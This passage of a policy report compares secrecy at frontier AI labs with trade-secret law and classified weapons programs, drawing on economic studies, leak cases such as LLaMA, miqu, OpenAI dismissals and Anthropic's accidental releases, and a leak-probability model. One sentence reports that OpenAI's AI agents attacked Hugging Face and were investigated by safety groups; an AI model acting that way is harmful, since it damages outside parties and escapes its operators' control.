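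In *Trade secrets and innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) studied a different legal change, state courts' adoption of the inevitable disclosure doctrine, and reached a less favorable conclusion. The doctrine can keep an employee from joining a rival because she knows too much. They compared inventors in states that adopted it with inventors in unaffected states and found that it reduced innovation, as measured by inventors' patents.

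Contigiani and colleagues tested whether the decline came from inventors moving less and so combining fewer ideas from different companies, and found no support for this. Some of the decline seems to reflect companies choosing secrecy over patents. The results also fit the idea that inventors have less reason to produce visible work if they can't use it to attract another employer. This complicates the usual account of Silicon Valley, in which movement between companies helps innovation mainly by mixing ideas.

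Png found more research where trade secrets had stronger protection, whereas Contigiani and colleagues found less innovation. The studies measure different things, and a company can spend more on research while patenting less of what it discovers. Png studied the uniform act, which mainly helps a company against people who take its secrets, while Contigiani and colleagues studied inevitable disclosure, which restrains employees who have taken nothing. Research on noncompetes is also mixed. Some economists find that companies invest less per employee where courts enforce noncompetes strictly, and others find that established knowledge-based firms invest more.

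For AI labs, the results offer some support for California's combination of strong trade secret law and free movement. A lab there can sue someone who takes its files, but its researchers still have reason to build a reputation with other employers. That reason weakens as labs stop publishing, because people outside the company then can't see a researcher's best work.

### What nondisclosure agreements suppress

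Most private-sector US employers now use nondisclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. Beginning in 2019, three states barred companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct and gave workers more protection against retaliation for speaking out.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what workers then wrote on the employer-review website Glassdoor. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that average ratings fell by about 5 percent, which is less than a fifth of a star for a company with 3.5 stars out of five. Reviewers also wrote more negative comments and hid details about themselves less often, and workers made more complaints to federal agencies.

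The change suggests that some workers had been complying with secrecy without supporting it. Working conditions presumably did not worsen just as the laws took effect, so the most likely explanation is that workers felt safer describing them. The laws also protected workers against retaliation, so it is hard to tell whether they had feared a lawsuit or losing their jobs.

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found a similar change in the press. After states weakened these agreements, affected companies received more news coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and the coverage was more negative in tone. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier labs are highly visible, but most have far fewer employees than a typical large company.

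Exposure may also lead employers to fix problems. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after states limited nondisclosure agreements, workplace safety and other conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster.

None of these studies shows that employees want to reveal technical secrets. A worker who wants to report harassment may be happy to protect a chemical formula. If anything, the results suggest that a lab could let its staff speak more freely about misconduct and become more attractive to recruits without revealing its techniques.

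### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The largest American experiment with compulsory secrecy for private inventions began in July 1940, when Congress let the patent office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted, and applicants could not appeal. They could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if the government used it and they eventually got their patent. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

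*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how patent examiners sent sensitive applications to reviewers from four military and civilian agencies. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the information could help the enemy. A single agency could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one, and officials tended to leave orders in place out of caution.

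By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about one in every 25 applications filed during the war. In computing and communications, including radar, between a quarter and a third of applications were secret at the program's height. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis because the government treated them differently.

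To see how firms reacted, Gross compared their patenting before and after the war. He included only firms that had received at least one secrecy order, to avoid comparing firms in military technologies with firms in unrelated industries. The table compares firms that had all their wartime applications in a technology area made secret with firms that had almost none made secret. It gives the estimated difference in how their chance of patenting in that area changed from the early 1930s, in percentage points.

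| Type of firm | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before the war | −22 | −18 | −18 |

Small firms and firms without a government research contract abandoned the areas affected by secrecy orders in large numbers, and they were still less likely to patent there more than ten years after the orders ended. Some stopped patenting altogether. Most of the effect came from firms that had received orders on a high proportion of their patent applications. The estimates for contractors and for larger firms are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

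These figures don't show whether a firm stopped inventing or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks research itself probably fell, because small firms reacted most even though large firms find it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, though the difference had disappeared by 1949. The evidence covers only one company, and competitors may have sold products that did the same job.

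The orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could be secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. Gross used this difference to measure secrecy's effect on follow-on invention, comparing secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among patents from firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Most of the gap was in citations from patents filed three or four years afterwards, and it then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas.

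He found no such loss for secret inventions by wartime research contractors, who could ask permission to share them with military suppliers. The government had chosen these contractors for their expertise, so they were not a random group. But their experience suggests that compulsory secrecy does less harm when the inventor has a government customer and the people who need the invention can still see it.

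The orders also seem to have kept secrets. Gross tracked how often new technical words from patent titles appeared in the text of other patents and in millions of digitized books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other new patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped once the orders ended and stayed higher. Other wartime security measures may partly explain this, and the test covers only what appeared in print, so it would not detect a foreign agent copying a secret design.

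### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Secrecy orders have been much rarer under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to Gross, the patent office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, while receiving 5.8 million applications. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identifies 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under an order the government later lifted. These orders lasted about four years on average.

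The effect of these orders is hard to measure because nobody can cite a patent they cannot see. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore examined citations to the older inventions on which each secret patent had built. Suppose someone improves a radio antenna and officials make the improvement secret. Engineers who would have built on the improvement, and cited both designs, never do so. The original antenna then receives fewer citations than a similar antenna whose improved version became public.

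The main comparison covers 505 older inventions linked to secrecy orders that lasted more than three years, and 1,244 similar inventions linked to ordinary patents. Both groups had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. During the secrecy period, those linked to secret patents received about 41 percent fewer citations. The gap was 45 percent when the count continued for five years after publication. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gave smaller reductions, of 29 and 33 percent.

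De Rassenfosse and colleagues also checked secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, because patent applications stayed unpublished for longer than that anyway, and the researchers found none. They also found that secrecy orders reduced citations more among companies that did no research for the Pentagon than among those that did. The decline is therefore unlikely to mean only that defense companies had stopped patenting in sensitive fields.

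De Rassenfosse and colleagues have two reservations about Gross's study. Formal records of patent citations begin only in 1947, so he could not observe follow-on invention while the wartime orders were in force. The war also brought enormous military investment, which makes it hard to apply his results to other periods. The studies also differ on how long the damage lasts. Gross saw the gap fade among later inventions, whereas de Rassenfosse and colleagues found it persisted for at least five years after publication. But both found that a temporary order can permanently prevent some inventions.

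Evidence from a law that reduced secrecy also supports the view that disclosure helps inventors. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* reports that patenting and research spending rose after Congress made the patent office publish applications sooner. While Congress was considering the law, 26 Nobel laureates warned that early publication would discourage invention.

### The costs of each kind of secrecy

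No study compares corporate and compulsory secrecy for the same invention, so any ranking of their harms is partly a judgment. Where employees can change jobs freely, a company has more trouble keeping what it learns to itself, but other companies can build on it. Fear of losing secrets has not stopped California companies from investing heavily in research. Wartime secrecy orders kept inventions out of print more reliably, but they drove small firms out of important fields and delayed products.

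Some of the harm that economists attribute to secrecy orders would also arise under corporate secrecy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that an invention under a secrecy order resembles a trade secret in terms of disclosure. Outsiders cannot build on a hidden technique, whether a company or the state decided to hide it. A secrecy order also restricts the owner, who may be unable to sell, license or discuss the invention. Classification could stop former employees from using the invention at their next job, which trade secret law often fails to do.

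Society probably gains when a technique that mainly makes chatbots cheaper spreads to other labs. But a leak could do great harm if the technique would help someone build a weapon, and preventing that harm might justify losing some inventions.

### From patents to AI labs

Almost all the evidence on compulsory secrecy concerns inventions that their owners had wanted to patent, which would have made them public. Frontier labs already hide most of their valuable techniques, so classifying one would take little away from the public. The 41 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much follow-on work would be lost. Any loss would arise because researchers could no longer take the technique to another lab, and because the company might face limits on using it.

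Know-how is also harder to put under a secrecy order than a patent application, which describes an invention in writing and is filed with a government office. Officials would usually have to rely on a lab to tell them what it had discovered. In August 1945, the officials who ran the wartime program worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. An AI company that expected to lose control of its best ideas would have a similar reason to tell the government less, even if its researchers did not object to secrecy.

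Wartime conditions probably made compulsory secrecy easier to accept. Many inventors wanted to help defeat Germany and Japan, and the government was buying a large share of what industry made. An AI lab in peacetime, by contrast, has commercial customers and rivals abroad. But most frontier labs are rich, and several work for the Pentagon, so they are more like the large contractors Gross describes than the small firms that suffered most. A start-up that depended on a single technique would be much more vulnerable to a secrecy order.

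AI also advances faster than most of the technologies in these studies. At the pace of improvement cited in the RAND study, four years of better algorithms would cut the computing power needed for a given result to about one sixty-fourth. A technique classified for that long might be worth very little by the time anyone could use it. That would make a long order more harmful and harder to justify, since rivals would probably have found something better in the meantime.

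The mobility studies cover thousands of ordinary engineers and inventors, while only a few hundred very highly paid researchers may know a lab's most important techniques. Like the narrow specialists in Michigan, these researchers have skills that are most valuable to their employer's rivals. But they have far more bargaining power, and a competitor can afford to pay them through a long noncompete or fight a lawsuit on their behalf. Averages are also less useful for such a small group, because a rule that reduced departures by 8 percent would do little for secrecy if a researcher who knew the crucial technique still left.

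The end of Anthropic's lock-up in 2027 will offer a rough natural experiment, with OpenAI's staff as the comparison group if OpenAI is still private. A rise in departures and leaks at Anthropic alone would be stronger evidence that money had kept people quiet than a rise at both companies. The comparison would be far from perfect, because the companies differ in many ways and Anthropic's staff can sell some shares earlier, but it would be the first evidence of this kind about AI researchers themselves.

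## Case reports: leaks from AI labs and from classified weapons programs

Both systems of secrecy have failed publicly, and the individual cases offer another kind of evidence about why people break the rules. These cases are easy to misuse, because lists of them mix events that have little in common. People can list a dozen incidents at AI labs to argue that companies can't keep secrets, or cite the physicists who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union to argue that classification can't be trusted.

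### What counts as a leak

For this comparison, a leak is an occasion on which one person's act, or one mistake, lets a protected secret reach somebody its owner has not approved. Counting occasions instead of documents prevents one person who copied a vast archive from outweighing everyone else. Leaks through insiders fall into five types:

- theft for a foreign state, in which someone takes a secret to help a government
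- theft for a rival, in which someone takes it to a competitor or to a company of their own
- unauthorized disclosure, in which someone with legitimate access gives it to the press, the public or an outside group
- accidental exposure, in which nobody meant to release anything
- knowledge carried by a job change, in which someone uses at a new employer what they remember from the old one

A theft or an unauthorized disclosure shows that at least one insider rejected the secrecy rule or wanted something else more. An accidental leak isn't evidence of whether employees accept the rule, since a loyal employee can misconfigure a website. Employees who change jobs probably transfer more technical knowledge than all the other types of leak combined, but these transfers leave almost no record, so any list of known cases omits most of them.

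Outside hackers don't need an insider's cooperation, so their intrusions are evidence about computer security and say little about researchers.

### Two sets of weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It defended sharing models with researchers and asked at least one website to take a copy down.

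The request came too late, because the link had already spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. In June two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company's vetting and safeguards seemed to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). A month later Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so it evidently didn't regard the loss of control as a disaster.

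The second leak began on January 28, 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It came close to GPT-4 on one test, and people guessed that it belonged to the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch commented under the post that the user "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal.

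No one has shown that a Meta or Mistral researcher was responsible for either leak. Meta had shared its files with academics and Mistral with customers. These recipients had no company shares to lose and may have had little idea why the companies wanted the weights kept private. A company that shares weights widely relies on the cooperation of people it doesn't pay or know. Classified programs also use outside contractors, but the government vets each person who gets access.

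### OpenAI's forum and its dismissals

A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

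The public learned of this embarrassing security failure in July 2024. Everyone at that meeting had known about it for about fifteen months, while hardly anyone outside had heard of it. This is decent evidence that a lab's staff can keep a secret when they want to or have to. OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements were in force for most of that time, so fear may explain some of the silence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one source, but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

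Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes an interview in which Aschenbrenner later gave his version. He had shared a document about safety and security with some outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he said was normal at OpenAI then. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he said was already public. He also said OpenAI told him that his security memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

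Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the document or the company's records. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI fired him for sharing a planning date, even though he wanted stricter secrecy about its techniques. Counting his case as a researcher's rebellion against confidentiality would be a mistake.

OpenAI dismissed three more researchers in the autumn of 2026. It said on October 1 that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", partly in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

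The reports do not identify the information or the organization. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, when they investigated how the company's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face that July. But the Journal did not link the dismissals to that investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

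All three had been writing openly about the dangers of AI. Balesni put the chance that it would kill everyone above 10 percent. Korbak wrote on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him three weeks later, citing his handling of information, not his opinions. Whether these dismissals fall under the last-resort exception that the "Right to Warn" signers wanted depends on facts that OpenAI has not released.

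### Anthropic's accidents

In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic closed access after Fortune told it about the files, and that it blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software. The software made uploaded files public unless the user chose otherwise.

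Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The code was for the "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other programs and sets limits on its behavior. It did not include model weights. The company called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

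The second accident was more serious commercially than the first because competitors could study the harness to improve their own tools. Such an accident can also end a trade secret's legal protection, whereas a classified document stays classified after a leak.

In April, a handful of people in a private Discord chat group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities, and it said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). "Leaked" is too strong a word, since nobody reported that the group had copied the weights or used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, guessed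 that thousands of people at the approved organizations had access and said of the incident, "It was bound to happen." The Discord episode is no evidence for his further conclusion that China must already have the model.

### The atomic spies

Military guards, mail censorship and wartime patriotism helped protect the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but Soviet intelligence still obtained its most important design. At least three people at its Los Alamos laboratory passed information about the bomb to the Soviets.

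Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He began giving secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and continued after Britain sent him to the United States. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, approached the Soviets in 1944, when he was 19. David Greenglass, an army machinist, handed over sketches and part of a trigger mechanism. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had recruited him.

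Fuchs described the design of the American plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in June 1945, before the United States tested it on July 16. The laboratory had decided to concentrate on this design only the previous summer, so it had kept the essentials secret for less than a year. The Soviet Union tested a copy on August 29, 1949. It had spent most of the four years between the tests finding uranium, building reactors and checking the stolen information, so that interval does not show how long classification kept the design secret.

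Historians still disagree about how much the spies helped. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies that they saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), is less sure that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he thinks they removed a great deal of uncertainty. Having the design from both Fuchs and Hall made it less likely that the Americans had planted it. The American government also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

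It seems more plausible that the leaked designs saved two or three years than that they saved no time, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. If so, a few people seriously damaged a program with tens of thousands of employees, almost all of whom kept quiet.

Classification also failed to stop scientists from taking knowledge with them when they left. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos and then gone home. They drew on what they remembered, and Britain tested its own plutonium bomb in October 1952. Because Britain was an ally, this was much less alarming than Soviet espionage, but it resembles what happens when a researcher moves to another AI lab.

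### Three later cases

In 1995 officials began investigating whether China had stolen the design of an American warhead, and by 1996 Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, was a leading suspect. They never charged him with passing anything to China. But they found that he had copied files used to simulate nuclear weapons onto tapes and an insecure computer, and in 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts. After nine months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. Prosecutors dropped the others, and the judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

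Some Asian American academic groups responded by urging scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. An overzealous investigation can evidently discourage the cooperation a secrecy system needs. The risk would be considerable at frontier AI labs, where many of the researchers come from China.

The other two cases involve people who had clearances but did not design weapons. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance. He had signed a secrecy agreement but argued that his oath had been to the Constitution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that one of the programs he exposed, which collected Americans' phone records, had been illegal. But a House committee said that most of what he took had nothing to do with privacy and that he had badly damaged national security.

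Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared intelligence about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with friends on Discord, apparently to impress them. He began in 2022, and his superiors cautioned him that autumn about how he handled classified information. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he received a 15-year sentence.

### The cases side by side

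The table classifies each case by whether pay, belief or carelessness best explains it. Detection time runs from the first known breach until the owner or the authorities noticed it. The entries for Li and Alfozan are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

| Case | What got out | Time to detection | Known harm | Pay, belief or carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Days | Meta lost control of who used the model | Unclear; perhaps a belief in open access |
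| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of model design | Not public | None shown | None of these; an outside hacker |
| miqu, 2024 | Weights of an old model | Days | Slight | Carelessness or enthusiasm |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2024 | A planning document, on Aschenbrenner's account | Not public | None shown | Disputed |
| Anthropic files and code, 2026 | Release plans; product code | Unknown for the files; outsiders spotted both | Rivals could study the code | Carelessness |
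| Mythos access, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Weeks | No reported attacks | Unclear |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Unidentified information | Not public | None shown | Possibly belief |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents on AI computing systems | 19 months | Unclear | Pay: his own start-up |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Files about Grok | Weeks | None proven | Pay: a job at a rival |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | Two days for one device | None shown | Not established |
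| Klaus Fuchs | Bomb design and uranium separation | About 8 years | Probably sped up the Soviet bomb | Belief: communism |
| Theodore Hall | Bomb design | About 6 years | Confirmed Fuchs's information | Belief: fear of an American monopoly |
| David Greenglass | Sketches and a component | About 5 years | Minor compared with Fuchs | Mostly belief, and family loyalty |
| Wen Ho Lee | Simulation files, with no proven recipient | About 5 years | None shown | Carelessness, on the proven facts |
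| Edward Snowden | Surveillance programs | Months | Disputed, as are the benefits | Belief: opposition to surveillance |
| Jack Teixeira | Military intelligence | Over a year | Exposed intelligence on the war | None of these; showing off |

The table includes only cases that became famous or reached the press, so the proportions mean little.

### What equity could not have bought

Money played a small part in atomic espionage. Greenglass accepted $500 from a Soviet courier, and Fuchs also took some money, which he later described as a way of proving his loyalty. Both had agreed to spy before they were paid. Hall volunteered because he thought it dangerous for only one country to have the bomb, so shares vesting over four years probably would not have changed his mind.

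The AI company cases in which the motive seems clearest, those of Ding and Li, involved personal gain. This doesn't show that AI researchers are greedier than physicists, because the penalties differ. Someone who sells atomic secrets in wartime risks execution, and few people would take that risk for money, so those who still spy do so mostly out of conviction. Ding received less than a year in prison. Money tempts more people when penalties are lighter, and companies may need equity partly to make up for the weaker threat of punishment.

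Equity gives people a reason to refuse a rival's offer, but it does much less to stop someone who thinks silence is wrong. Governments usually rely on vetting to keep out people who would leak out of conviction, but vetting also has a poor record with atomic spies. British security officers knew about Fuchs's communist past and cleared him anyway because the project needed physicists. Strict compartmentalization could have limited what he learned, but Los Alamos let its scientists discuss one another's work at regular meetings because the bomb would have taken longer without those meetings.

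AI researchers also hold strong beliefs, which could lead them either to leak techniques or to keep them secret. A researcher who feared that one company or country would control the most powerful systems might, like Hall, give the techniques behind them to others to restore a balance. A belief in open-source software could have the same effect. So could nationalism, as it did with Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s and used what he took from it to build uranium centrifuges for Pakistan. But a researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a strong reason to keep a powerful technique secret, and may only want to tell regulators or evaluators about the danger.

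No researcher at a frontier AI lab is publicly known to have given away a core technique out of conviction. This could mean that researchers support secrecy about techniques, or that any who leaked them haven't been caught.

### Missing cases

The atomic cases give a strong reason to take seriously the possibility that AI labs have had leaks nobody has found. In 1948 the public knew of no Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and a survey of known leaks would have made its security look excellent. Investigators found Fuchs only after American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages. The same work exposed Hall, but the government did not prosecute him, largely because a trial would have revealed that it could read those messages. Historians identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. If leaks from AI labs take five to eight years to surface, most of those since GPT-4 are still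 unknown. A company also can't read a foreign intelligence service's communications, so it might never find leaks to that service without a government's help.

Copied files are sometimes quicker to detect. UPI's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI tech for 2 Chinese companies* (2024) reports that Google's systems flagged Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded files from China. He had been taking files since May 2022. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that OpenAI found a hidden recorder about two days after Alfozan allegedly planted it. Prosecutors later described dozens of recorded meetings, so other recordings may have gone undetected for longer.

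Owners of secrets also have reasons to hide their losses. OpenAI avoided bad publicity by saying nothing about the 2023 intrusion, and the American government protected its codebreaking by not prosecuting Hall. At other times they may exaggerate them. A company can use a leak accusation against a rival or a troublesome employee, and officials under pressure to find a spy accused Lee. The public record therefore omits some real leaks and includes some doubtful ones.

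The groups also differ greatly in size. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, although most of them did not know what they were building. Well under one in a thousand is known to have spied. Millions of Americans held clearances when Snowden made his disclosures. A frontier lab has a few thousand employees at most, and the leading labs have kept their methods secret for only a few years. Classification has had eight decades to accumulate famous failures, so a longer list would not prove it works less well.

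Finally, AI companies' secrets lose their value much faster than weapons secrets. The bomb design that Fuchs gave away in 1945 was still worth copying four years later, and governments still guard parts of it. Mensch could dismiss the miqu leak because Mistral had better models by then. A year of secrecy may cover most of an AI technique's useful life, but it would be a failure for a weapons laboratory. A competitor with enough chips could also put a stolen technique to work within weeks, whereas the Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could use the bomb design.

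The harm from a leaked AI model may also be growing. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what hackers might do with it. The mild consequences of the LLaMA and miqu leaks are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone posted a current frontier model's weights online.

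## Models and expert judgment: how long a technique stays secret

Lists of known leaks cannot show how long an AI technique usually stays secret, because they omit undetected leaks. A mathematical model can produce an estimate without a complete list, and security specialists can make informed guesses, but both depend heavily on assumptions about the people who know the secret.

### Grimes's formula

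The physicist David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a large group could hide wrongdoing. He wanted to test popular claims, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula gives the chance that somebody on the inside exposes the secret within t years:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of insiders, and p is the chance that a given insider leaks in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p. If everyone acts independently, the chance that all N keep quiet is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this result as a yearly rate of leaks and multiplies it by t, the number of years, to get the number expected over the whole period. If leaks happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of none is exp(−expected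 number), where exp(x) means e^x and e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−expected number).

Because the formula treats a probability as a rate, the rate can never exceed one leak a year. The formula therefore never gives more than a 63 percent chance of a leak in the first year, even with a million insiders. This cap hardly matters for small groups, where multiplying the number of people by the number of years and by p gives nearly the same answer.

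To estimate p, Grimes worked backward from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, he used the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years. A 50 percent chance over six years implies about 0.116 leaks a year, which makes p roughly 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives almost the same value, with 6,700 people over 25 years. But the FBI's flawed forensic work, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as much.

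Grimes used the lowest value to give conspirators the best chance. Even then, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for ten years can have at most 1,257 members.

Grimes calculated p correctly, but part of his model was wrong. Three days after publication, a reader comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that the formula works only if the number of insiders stays the same. Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. His graphs for those groups showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

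In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced multiplication by time, t, with an integral that adds up the leak rate as the group of people who know the secret changes. His main results assumed a constant group, so the correction did not change them. The corrected version suits an AI technique better, because a few inventors know the technique at first and whole teams learn it later.

Grimes's data are a bigger problem. Another commenter, mjrobbins, objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one was more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously chosen the lowest. A low p is cautious when arguing that huge conspiracies fail, but a lab that relied on it could overestimate how safe its secrets are.

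Grimes also says that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, p would be about 400 in a million, a hundred times his figure. But he studied only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledges this and thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it, but nobody can check that without a list of the secrets that never came out.

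Five years later, Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused essentially the same value of p. He also rejected the objection that conspirators could compartmentalize what they knew, arguing that outside scientists would examine any false claim and expose it. That argument doesn't apply to AI techniques, because outsiders have no claim to examine when a lab says nothing, and labs can limit how many people know.

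Grimes's insiders told the public about abuses. People who know a training method rarely have a reason to call a journalist, but competitors do have a reason to hire them. Grimes's model also counts a leak only if it ends the secret, so Klaus Fuchs's reports to the Soviet Union would not have counted at the time.

### Adding job changes

Suppose that 100 people at a lab know a technique, and that each year 10 of them join rivals and new colleagues replace them. If each person who leaves independently has a 2 percent chance of passing the technique on, the chance that all ten keep quiet in the first year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one transfer that year is about 18 percent.

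| Assumption about the 100 people | At least one leak within a year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaks at Grimes's lowest rate | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Each leaks at Grimes's highest rate | 2.4% | 7% |
| Ten a year join rivals, and each has a 2% chance of passing it on | 18% | 45% |
| Ten a year join rivals, and each has a 10% chance of passing it on | 65% | 96% |

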